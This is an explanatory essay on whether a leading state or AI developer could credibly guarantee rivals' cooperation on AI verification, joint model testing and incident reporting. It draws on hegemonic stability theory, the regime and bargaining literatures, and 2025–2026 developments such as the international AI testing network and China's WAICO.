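# Can a dominant state or AI developer credibly guarantee cooperation among its rivals?

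## What would a dominant actor be guaranteeing, and to whom?

Each state or company competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would gain if its rivals let it check their work, tested dangerous models with it and warned it of accidents. Each also fears that a rival will take what it offers and give nothing back. One proposed remedy relies on a dominant actor, or leader, which is the state or company with a clear lead in AI capability or in the inputs to it, such as advanced chips. The leader would support a regime and give its members a guarantee. A regime is a set of rules, procedures and bodies through which actors cooperate on one matter, with or without a treaty. The idea resembles hegemonic stability theory, the claim that an open and orderly international system needs one dominant state to provide and enforce it.

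Suppose that a laggard, a rival that is behind the leader but still able to compete, runs several large AI data centres. The leader proposes that nobody widely release a new top model until tests show how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would visit everyone's data centres to check that no untested model is released. The same rules would apply to everyone, but nothing in them would stop the leader from keeping its lead, and the laggard would have to open its data centres to inspectors who may report to the leader.

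### What the laggard fears

One worry is that others will cheat. A state that takes precautions alone weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards of everyone else's AI, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Cheating could also bring large gains. The first to reach human-level AI might win influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Even a government that would rather go slowly may hurry if it expects its rivals to hurry.

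The laggard also has to worry about the leader itself. Inspectors in a data centre could learn what hardware it holds and where that hardware is vulnerable, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The problem is worse for AI than for most weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI look almost identical. To tell them apart, an inspector has to look closely at algorithms, training data and patterns of use, and so sees industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

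The leader would also have to guarantee the benefits that persuaded the laggard to sign, perhaps chips or access to its best models. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that promises of rewards can lack credibility too, since a state can end a profitable exchange as easily as it began one. If the leader cut off the benefits, the laggard would already have shown its data centres to inspectors and could not take that information back.

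A guarantee that answered these worries would need three parts. *Protection* is a promise to defend members against outsiders and against members who cheat. *Restraint* is a promise that the leader will not use its own power against those who cooperate. *Supply* is a promise of continued access to benefits such as chips, models or testing services. Supply matters because these benefits, unlike public goods, can be given to one customer and withheld from another. A public good is one that nobody can be shut out of and that one user's enjoyment does not use up. A general fall in the risk of AI accidents would be a public good, since a laggard would benefit whether or not it had joined.

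A leader strong enough to punish a member that cheats could also harm the laggard it is protecting, so the more the laggard values the protection, the more restraint it has to ask of the leader.

These guarantees are all promises about later conduct, and the laggard will discount them unless they are credible commitments, meaning ones that others believe because the promiser will still have reason to keep them when the time comes. A leader can try to supply that reason by tying its hands, which means ensuring that it would suffer for breaking the promise later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a public pledge that voters and foreign governments could hold against a leader who broke it. The leader can also show that it is serious by paying a sunk cost, one that it cannot recover whatever it does afterwards, such as money spent on an inspection agency.

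### Three tasks, and what each one costs a participant

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Baker and colleagues divide AI verification into two tasks. An inspector has to confirm that a country's declared chips did the work it claims, on models with the required properties, and that the country has no hidden data centre or large scattered stock of chips doing something else. They consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. They describe six largely independent ways to check: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that record data such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

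Some hardware methods could in principle confirm a claim without revealing the model behind it, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower schemes and interviews need little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states want a regime soon, and notes that many methods need substantial access to data centres. It recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that a visit to one exposes less of the other. In an early regime, the laggard would therefore have to put a good deal of trust in people.

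The laggard gives up a lot by revealing where its computing power sits, what it consists of and how it is guarded. It may also hand over some control. Baker and colleagues mention chips that would not run forbidden work. These would check compliance and enforce it in one step, and whoever held the key to them would control part of the laggard's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. For this task a laggard needs all three parts of the guarantee, and restraint most of all, because a map of its data centres stays useful to an attacker long after the agreement has lapsed.

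In shared model testing, the parties run tests together, or on each other's models, to find dangerous abilities. Both sides reveal secrets. The developer exposes its model and the weaknesses the tests find. The tester reveals the test, and a good test of whether a model can help with a nuclear or biological weapon contains some of what the tester's government knows about such weapons. Similarly, Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival.

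They judge testing to be a harder area for cooperation than research on verification, but by the latter they mean scientists from rival countries developing verification methods together, which requires far less of a government than admitting inspectors does. Joint testing is probably easier for the laggard in the example to accept than inspections. The laggard can choose which models to submit and which subjects to leave out, and if the arrangement collapses, it has lost only the information the tests had revealed by then. It still needs restraint in how the findings are used, and it needs supply if it comes to depend on the leader's testing services. Protection matters less, except where passing the tests delays a release and a rival skips them.

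Incident response is the least demanding form of cooperation. The parties warn each other when an AI system causes harm or escapes control, and perhaps help to contain the damage. Bucknall and colleagues would start with a common definition of an "AI incident", then add reporting standards that specify who receives what information and how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so the most useful reports would cover incidents that never reached the press. A party that reports an incident admits a failure and may teach a rival how to cause it again, but it can decide case by case how much to disclose. A fairly weak guarantee, that nobody will exploit a reported flaw before its owner has repaired it, might therefore be enough. Unsurprisingly, Washington and Beijing started with incident response, through the channel announced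 in September 2026.

### Allies, rivals and guarantors with a stake

An ally mainly wants a guarantor to protect it from third parties, while a rival mainly wants the guarantor to refrain from acting against it. The guarantor can therefore break its promise to an ally by doing nothing, but it breaks its promise to a rival by acting. This makes a long record of defending friends rather weak evidence about how a state would treat an opponent it had surpassed. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller similarly suggests that American reassurance and rewards may work better on other countries than on China, at least in the near term. He allows, however, that an AI project shared with American allies might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Beijing thought the allies would moderate American behaviour.

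It also matters whether the guarantor has a stake in the contest. A large power that polices a truce between two small neighbours may gain little from what its observers see, whereas a guarantor that is itself competing gains from nearly everything they see. What an inspector learns about the laggard's chips could help the leader's companies, its armed forces or both. Baker and colleagues leave room for a third party to do the inspecting, but the powerful leader would still be a competitor. They also count suppliers whom one side does not trust among the severe problems of verification features built into chips, and a laggard that buys its chips from the leader's companies has that problem.

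In AI, the guarantor would be making promises to its rivals while competing in the same race, and both facts make a credible guarantee harder to give. This applies to the United States facing China and to a leading company facing its competitors. Among companies, the lead also changes hands often enough to create further difficulties.

### Is any state dominant now?

The United States is the obvious candidate for the dominant actor. The newest estimates of its models' lead in months agree fairly well. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), published in the *New York Times* on 23 September, reports that Western experts generally put the leading American models around six months ahead of China's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and on 1 May put the lag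 at about eight months (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, in data that include models from December 2025.

CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its figure excludes any that companies on either side have kept private. Outsiders also cannot fully replicate its work because some of the tests are private. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models only two months older. CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant, and suggests CAISI may have a political agenda. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by four months since January. This shorter figure is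 sometimes cited in the same debate, but it measures the gap between open and closed models, not between countries.

Percentages make the lead look smaller, and they agree less well:

- Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and described the gap as effectively closed, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.
- Bloomberg Intelligence had it at 9% in May and 6% in June, in the account of ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
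- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), dated 9 October, gave around 3% and called that the lowest on record.

A record low of 3% in October and a figure of 2.7% in March cannot belong to the same series, so these points don't show a trend. CAISI's detailed results suggest why a percentage can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics test and DeepSeek V4 scored 97%. On a private programming test the scores were 78% and 44%, and on a cybersecurity test 71% and 32%. An average weighted toward tests on which every good model scores near 100% will show a small gap even if the gap on harder tests is large. The estimates in months therefore seem a better guide, though they also depend on the choice of tests.

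Chips are the one "undeniable advantage" that Volz and Metz grant the United States. No equally current figure sums up that advantage, but the computing power used in training gives some idea of its scale. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for Grok 4, an American model released in July 2025, and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September. The American figure is roughly 33 times larger. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, and they leave out the chips that serve customers and the skill with which engineers use them. Chinese firms use their chips well, having come within a few months of American firms despite American curbs on high-end chips, as the German broadcaster DW notes. Business Today reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, though this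 comparison probably understates Chinese spending because it misses state-backed funds.

The United States is clearly dominant in inputs and only modestly ahead in models. Because it could withhold those inputs, its promise to supply them has some value, but it could not count on keeping China behind for long. It would also face more than one lagging rival. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. A guarantee that satisfied one of those Chinese companies might do nothing for the rest.

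### Could a lead ever become decisive?

A lead of six months matters much more if it could turn into a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. According to Patell and Guest, Leopold Aschenbrenner and others claim that AI could bring this about. In this argument, a small lead may compound because better AI helps its owner build still better AI. The leader could then design new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks and perhaps disarm or block its rivals' nuclear forces, after which nothing would deter it.

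In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon rejects the last step. Nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army, and he thinks this would remain true even with very advanced AI. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and far fewer warheads, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A state that feared AI-driven hacking could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If missile defence became excellent, the state could smuggle small warheads into the attacker's cities in advance. A disarming first strike would also need an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he doubts nuclear strategy would be the main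 problem in that case.

Much of the disagreement is about how capable to assume the AI would be. On present evidence, Fearon has the stronger case on invasion of nuclear-armed states, which is the claim he mainly defends. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. Fearon's argument gives little reassurance to a country without nuclear weapons and none to a company.

Governments may still act on the fear. A state that expected a rival to gain such an advantage might start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be much weaker later. Patell and Guest want the United States to prevent this by showing that it would not threaten other nations' survival even if it could. The laggard in the example needs a broader promise. If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons already secure its survival, and it would want American restraint to protect its chip designs,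 its software and the weak points that inspectors would find, which those weapons do not defend.

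## Does cooperation need a dominant power?

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country looked after the world economy as a whole. Britain had done so before the First World War, but by the early 1930s it was preoccupied with the pound and jobs at home, and had "turned away from a leading world role" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). The United States had the means to take over but was unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs "one stabilizer" (quoted in an Independent Institute essay).

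MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger* lists the five duties he gave the stabilizer. It keeps its market open to goods that desperate producers cannot sell elsewhere. It also keeps lending abroad when other lenders stop, helps hold exchange rates steady, gets governments to coordinate their economic policies, and lends in a panic when nobody else will. Governments did the opposite in the 1930s. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930. A year later, the main central banks failed to mount a big enough rescue of the Austrian and German banking systems, and Britain abandoned the gold standard. Each government made things worse for the others by protecting its own economy.

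Kindleberger draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain this failure. Stability is a public good, so every country is tempted to let others provide it. An unusually large economy may gain enough from stability to provide it anyway.

The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin turned this into a theory about power. Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) argued that a large and technologically advanced economy wants open trade because openness raises its income and growth. Because trade is a small part of its economy, it can do without trade more easily than its partners, so it can threaten to close its market to countries that keep theirs closed. Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) compares the dominant state to a government that provides order and collects revenue in return. The dominant state writes the rules to suit itself.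 Over time, keeping order costs it more and its technology spreads to others, until a rising state is strong enough to demand different rules. Gilpin thought that a major war had usually settled the dispute.

### A leader that pays and a leader that charges

Kindleberger's leader is benign. It provides the public good because it gains the most from it, and smaller countries benefit without contributing. Gilpin's leader is coercive, since it makes others contribute and sets terms that favour itself. Krasner's is closer to Gilpin's because it relies heavily on the threat to close its market.

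A laggard considering a guarantee would want to know whether the leader was benign or coercive. A benign leader's promise to supply a good is fairly believable, because the leader would want the good to exist even if nobody thanked it. A coercive leader's promise to protect against cheats is also fairly believable, because it keeps the system going by punishing others. Neither version of the theory explains why the leader would restrain itself. The benign version more or less assumes restraint, and in the coercive version the leader's only reason to lead is the power to set the terms. The theory therefore explains fairly well why a leader would offer an arrangement, but much less well why a rival should accept it.

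### Can a few large states do it together?

In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), Duncan Snidal made the distinction between benign and coercive leaders central to his criticism of the theory. He argued that both versions rest on two assumptions, one of which is that the benefits are public goods. Many are not. Only members benefited from agreements under the GATT, the postwar trade treaty, and some later codes on trade barriers benefited only the countries that signed them. A leader that can exclude others can also make them contribute, so it doesn't need to be generous.

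The other assumption is that states cannot act together to provide a public good. Olson's own work suggested that small groups often can, because each member's contribution is large enough to matter and the others notice if it is missing. Snidal used simple formal models to show that a leader's decline could even leave everyone better off. As the second-ranking states grow, they gain more from the good and can provide part of it themselves. They also have less reason to think their contribution makes no difference.

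Suppose, for illustration, that a verification network costs 10 to build. If state A gains 12 from it and state B gains 1, A builds it alone and comes out 2 ahead, while B benefits without paying. Now suppose that A declines and B rises, so that A gains 7 and B gains 6. The network is still worth 13 in total, but A would lose 3 by building it alone and B would lose 4, so neither does. If they pay 5 each, A comes out 2 ahead and B 1 ahead, the same as when A paid for everything. Both would also gain from any other split in which A pays more than 4 and less than 7.

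A and B do have to trust each other. If the builders spend the money as it arrives and B then backs out, A has lost 5 and has no network. B has no reason to back out in this example, because the project would fail without B's share and B would give up a gain of 1. But A has to be confident that B judges the payoffs the same way. Haggling could also stop the project, since A would like to pay 4.1 and B would like A to pay 6.9.

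Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If ten states each gain 1.3 from the network, the total gain is still 13. They could pay 1 each, but any eight of them could cover the cost at 1.25 each and still benefit. Each state can therefore hope to be one of the two that pay nothing. If three refuse to pay, the network isn't built, because the other seven would each have to pay more than they gain.

In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed with Snidal that a leader's decline need not end cooperation, but they considered his defence of the claim ill-founded and offered another model. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that several great powers can act as a "group hegemon", but only if an institution shapes their behaviour, because otherwise they face mistrust, poor information and broken promises.

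### Can institutions outlast the leader?

In *The demand for international regimes*, Robert Keohane (1982) observed that earlier studies of regimes that assumed rational states had concentrated on the role of a dominant power. He asked instead why governments would want regimes, and gave his full answer in *After Hegemony* (1984).

Governments often miss deals that would benefit both sides because each is unsure whether the other will deliver, and because every new bargain takes time and money to negotiate. A regime makes deals easier to reach by giving governments a standing place to meet, agreed definitions and regular reports on what everyone is doing. It also connects each deal to many others, so a government caught cheating on a small matter damages its standing on larger ones.

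If A and B in the example each pay 5 towards the network and must also spend 1 on checking whether the other is paying, B's gain disappears. If checking costs each of them 2, the project as a whole makes a loss. A joint fund that holds both payments until the second arrives would remove most of the need to check, and would probably cost very little to run.

Keohane then argued that a regime is hard to set up but much easier to keep, so governments have good reason to retain one after the state that built it has weakened. He tested this on the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. In 1979, during the Iranian revolution, its members scrambled for supplies and helped drive up the price. When war between Iraq and Iran cut supplies again in late 1980, the agency encouraged governments and companies to draw on their stocks instead, and there was less panic.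 This supports his argument only modestly, since stocks were also unusually high in 1980.

Keohane accepted that American dominance had helped to create the postwar regimes. He argued mainly that they could survive after that dominance declined. His argument is less encouraging for AI than it may seem, because an inspection regime for AI data centres would have to be built from nothing, and he thought a dominant power was most useful at that stage.

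### The historical record

The theory generalises from two cases, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, and it has not explained even those especially well. Krasner divided the years from 1820 to the 1970s into six periods and found that the distribution of power fully explained how open trade was in only three of them. Trade became more open between 1900 and 1913 although Britain was already in decline. It became less open between the wars although the United States had by far the largest economy. It stayed open after 1960 while the American lead shrank. Krasner argued that governments keep old policies until a great shock forces a change, partly because the policies create domestic interests that defend them.

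Other scholars asked whether Britain had done what the theory requires of a leader. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Nineteenth-Century Tariff Levels in Europe*, found little sign that Britain had used its power to lower other countries' tariffs. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen similarly argued in *Golden Fetters* (1992) that the gold standard before 1914 had depended on central banks helping one another. When the London bank Barings nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England, supposedly the world's lender of last resort, had to borrow gold from France and Russia.

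Six periods and two leaders are too few to support firm conclusions, and scholars disagree about how to measure dominance. Still, the interwar years are strong evidence that a dominant economy is not enough, because the country that has it may choose not to lead. The years after 1960 are reasonable evidence that cooperation can continue as a leader weakens. There is much less evidence that a demanding regime can start without a leader.

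### What could a leader in AI withhold?

Snidal's objection about public goods applies to some of the benefits of AI cooperation and not to others.

| Benefit | Can the supplier shut others out? | Does one user leave less for the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of accidents | No | No |
| Incident warnings sent to everyone | No | No |
| Published test methods | No | No |
| Test findings about a particular model | Yes | No |
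| Access to an unreleased model | Yes | Hardly |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes |

The upper rows depend on someone choosing to publish. A warning sent privately between two governments helps only those two. Test methods, too, are sometimes shared and sometimes withheld. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives away its testing software, Inspect, and that institutes in several other countries, including the United States, use it. But Canada's institute argues for holding back the material behind tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. The tests a laggard would most like to see are therefore the least likely to become public goods.

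Everyone benefits from the lower risk a verification network brings, but whoever runs the network can keep the inspection data to itself or sell access to it. Suppose the network costs A 10 and is worth 12 to A and 6 to B, and A can shut B out. A comes out 2 ahead if it lets B in free and 7 ahead if it charges B 5, which still leaves B 1 better off than with nothing. A leader in chips and models is in much the same position, and it can also use its control over supply as leverage on other matters.

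### Who supplies these goods today?

The United States led at first. In November 2024 its Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the American institute as chair, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* from NIST, the US standards agency. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the UK. Members already shared the costs. For work that included research on AI-generated fakes, the United States promised $3.8 million that year, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year.

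American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which is a good reason to agree on methods. Meta had already released the model for anyone to download, so the testers did not need a government's permission to use it.

Others then took over more of the work. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists no American body among that exercise's contributors. The same three countries led a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of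 three members that ran the third exercise's cybersecurity tests.

The Trump administration had meanwhile dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which measured China's lag. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

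The United States stayed in the network, and CAISI hosted the December meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for American interests. All ten members remained in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document. The guidance covers topics such as choosing the right tests, making results comparable and keeping proper logs. It builds on an American document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

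Keohane would have expected the network to survive a change of policy in the country that founded it, and it did. But this was an easy test, because the United States stayed in, the work costs little, and members can agree on how to keep logs without revealing secrets. An inspection regime would require far more of its members.

Spending on AI testing fits the benign version of the theory poorly. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American equivalent's at $10 million. Britain has no major AI developer, yet it spends several times as much on its institute as the United States, the leader in AI. These figures understate the total American effort, because American companies and security agencies also test models. But much of that effort is not a public good, because it does not benefit other countries.

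Britain's spending has not secured it reliable access to new models, and its institute cannot compel a company to hand one over. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the request was made partly because the companies were American. Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The restriction lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

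In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain can keep supplying testers, software and guidance, but the models come from American companies, and the American government has shown that it can interrupt a close ally's access to them.

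Some cooperation happens without a dominant power. On 13 October Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks of advanced AI and to explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). All 193 United Nations member states set up a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment in July 2026, according to Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). A published assessment is about as pure a public good as AI governance offers, and no dominant state had to fund this one alone.

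Incident warnings are scarcer. An American task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, but a report to Washington does not by itself warn anyone abroad. A few days later, around 400 scientists called for an international body to keep a registry of serious incidents that would eventually be public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

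### What happens when two suppliers compete?

China is not in the network and has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Xinhua, the state news agency, describes it in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) as a step towards making AI "an international public good". The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026).

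WAICO so far has a headquarters city, a list of members and the aims of keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's reports of the signing mention no inspections, joint tests or incident warnings. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries the day after the signing. This was the most concrete offer, but training places are not a public good, because China can decide who gets them.

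The United States has its own group for such benefits. The State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, in December 2025, and India joined two months later, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026).

Kindleberger expected trouble from this kind of rivalry. At the end of his book, he listed three outcomes for the world economy to avoid: the United States and the European Community competing for leadership, each blocking the other's plans without offering its own, and a repeat of 1929 to 1933, when one power was unable to lead and the other was unwilling. The third now seems uncomfortably close to the situation in AI. Britain would like to be an "honest broker" on AI but lacks the models. Donald Trump, who leads the country that has them, dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme",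 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Gilpin would predict that a rising China builds institutions with rules that suit China, and that states then argue over whose rules apply. WAICO is an early but mild sign of this, because it has so few rules so far. Snidal's argument is more hopeful, because a small group, such as two large states, can provide a public good together if each member gains a lot from it. But both states would have to contribute to the same good, which they would not be doing by running separate organisations.

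The effects of competition probably differ by benefit. Where a supplier can choose its customers, as with chips, models and training, competition should help third countries, because each supplier has to offer more to attract them. It does little harm to published test methods, since anyone can use what either side publishes. It does the most damage to inspections and warnings, because these lose much of their value if they leave out the other main developer. If the network in the example were worth only half as much to A without B in it, A would be paying 10 for something worth 3.5, and would sensibly build nothing.

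Neither the network nor WAICO could currently run inspections covering both the United States and China, because each organisation includes only one of them. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September connects the two, but it is a direct arrangement between rivals. If they set up inspections the same way, they would be in the position of A and B with gains of 7 and 6, except that B would also let A's inspectors into its data centres.

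## Why is a promise of restraint from the stronger side hard to believe?

A laggard that lets a stronger rival inspect its data centres has to trust that rival to show restraint later, when it may be even stronger. Research on the causes of war suggests that even if the rival is sincere today, its sincerity would not be enough to make its promise credible.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments fight when they could agree on roughly the division a war would produce and avoid destroying things they both want. He gave two main answers. Governments may hide or exaggerate their strength and determination, so that each misjudges what the other would accept. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which there is a deal both prefer to war but at least one expects the other to break it.

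### War without secrets

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) studied commitment problems by assuming that neither side has any secrets. He thought explanations based on hidden information misread some wars. In 1939, for example, the British government became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler, and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, admitted he saw no "way of accommodating him".

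Suppose a leader and a laggard in AI divide benefits worth 100 a year. If they went to war now, each would have a 50% chance of winning. The winner would take all the benefits, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. Fighting now is therefore worth 40 a year to each side on average (half of 80), so both would do better with an equal split, which gives each 50.

Now suppose both sides know that AI will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%. From then on, the leader could expect 72 a year from a war (90% of 80), so it would accept no less in a negotiation, and the laggard would get at most 28. The laggard does better by fighting now, which gets it an expected 40 a year. The leader could try to buy it off by handing over all 100 this year, 60 more than the laggard would get by fighting. But in each later year the laggard would get 12 less than if it had fought, which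 would cancel out the 60 after five years. If the laggard looks much further ahead than that, it still attacks.

The leader could prevent the war if its rival believed a promise to keep accepting 50 after the leader becomes stronger. But no court could enforce that promise, and the leader would gain 22 a year by breaking it. Both sides know this in advance, so even though neither has misjudged anything, they fight a war that neither wants.

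Modest shifts in power don't have this effect. In Powell's model, sufficiently patient states are sure to fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. With d at 0.2, the leader's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If it rose only from 50% to 70%, the laggard could still get 44 a year by waiting, and it would wait. The danger comes from how far and how fast a lead is likely to grow, and much less from its present size.

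Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. If whoever strikes first gains a large military edge, a state that chooses to talk gives that edge to its opponent. States may also bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, so a side that concedes now is weaker in the next negotiation. Access to data centres could be such a concession, since what inspectors learn might help an attacker. But in Powell's model, a long series of small concessions need not lead to war as long as each changes the balance only slightly. Opening data centres a few at a time would therefore be safer than opening them all at once, provided that no single visit revealed something crucial.

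### A game about restraint

Patell and Guest adapted this reasoning to AI. They start from the hardest case, in which the leader is sure to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless the laggard attacks first. Their game has three moves:

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal of restraint that carries a cost, m.
2. The laggard sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, which costs each side c, or waits.
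3. If the laggard has waited, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive leader would gain V_D from domination, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The laggard would lose V_B, which is more than a war would have cost it. If the leader holds back, both sides end at zero.

Say that V_D is 50, V_B is 100 and c is 10.

A leader loses nothing by announcing restraint, so leaders that meant it and leaders that didn't would both announce it, and the laggard would learn nothing. Fearon made the same point about threats. If a listener responded to such statements, every speaker would make whichever one got the best response, and the listener would soon stop responding. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had dismissed such warnings in advance as "some blustering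 in St. Petersburg". The warnings were true, but Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing, and a true promise of restraint can fail to convince for the same reason.

The leader might therefore take on a sunk cost, perhaps by spending a large sum, m, on an inspection agency. By the third move, that money is gone whatever the leader does. An aggressive leader then gets 50 − m if it exploits its advantage and −m if it doesn't, so it exploits its advantage however large m was.

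The payment could still have helped if only restrained leaders were willing to make it. Costly signals can work this way for threats, as Fearon explains, because a state that doesn't really want to fight may be afraid to mobilise its troops. But with promises of restraint, an aggressive leader gains more from peace than a restrained one does. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 for peace, because peace only saves it the 10 it would lose in a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because peace saves it the same 10 and then lets it collect 50, so it would match any payment a restrained leader was willing to make.

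A leader that ties its hands incurs a penalty m only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive leader now compares 50 − m with zero, so it holds back if m is at least 50. In general, the penalty has to be at least as large as V_D. Both kinds of leader would accept such a penalty to avoid a war, so the laggard still cannot tell which kind it faces. But it no longer needs to know, because both will behave the same way.

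Patell and Guest also consider two kinds of cost described by the political scientist Kai Quek. *Instalment costs* must be paid later whatever the leader does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. *Reducible costs* are paid now but recovered through good behaviour, like a deposit. The table shows how an aggressive leader would respond to each type of cost when it is set at 60.

| Type of cost | When the leader pays | Result if it exploits | Result if it holds back | What it does |
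|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | −10 | −60 | Exploits |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | −10 | −60 | Exploits |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it exploits | −10 | 0 | Holds back |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it holds back | −10 | 0 | Holds back |

A leader's willingness to accept a penalty could reveal its intentions in one case. An aggressive leader might fear that the laggard would catch up if the leader left its advantage unused. If it feared this more than an immediate war, and the penalty were at least 60, it would refuse the penalty and fight. A restrained leader would accept the penalty, so the laggard could tell the two apart. This case is rather unusual because it requires a leader that prefers immediate war to peaceful competition.

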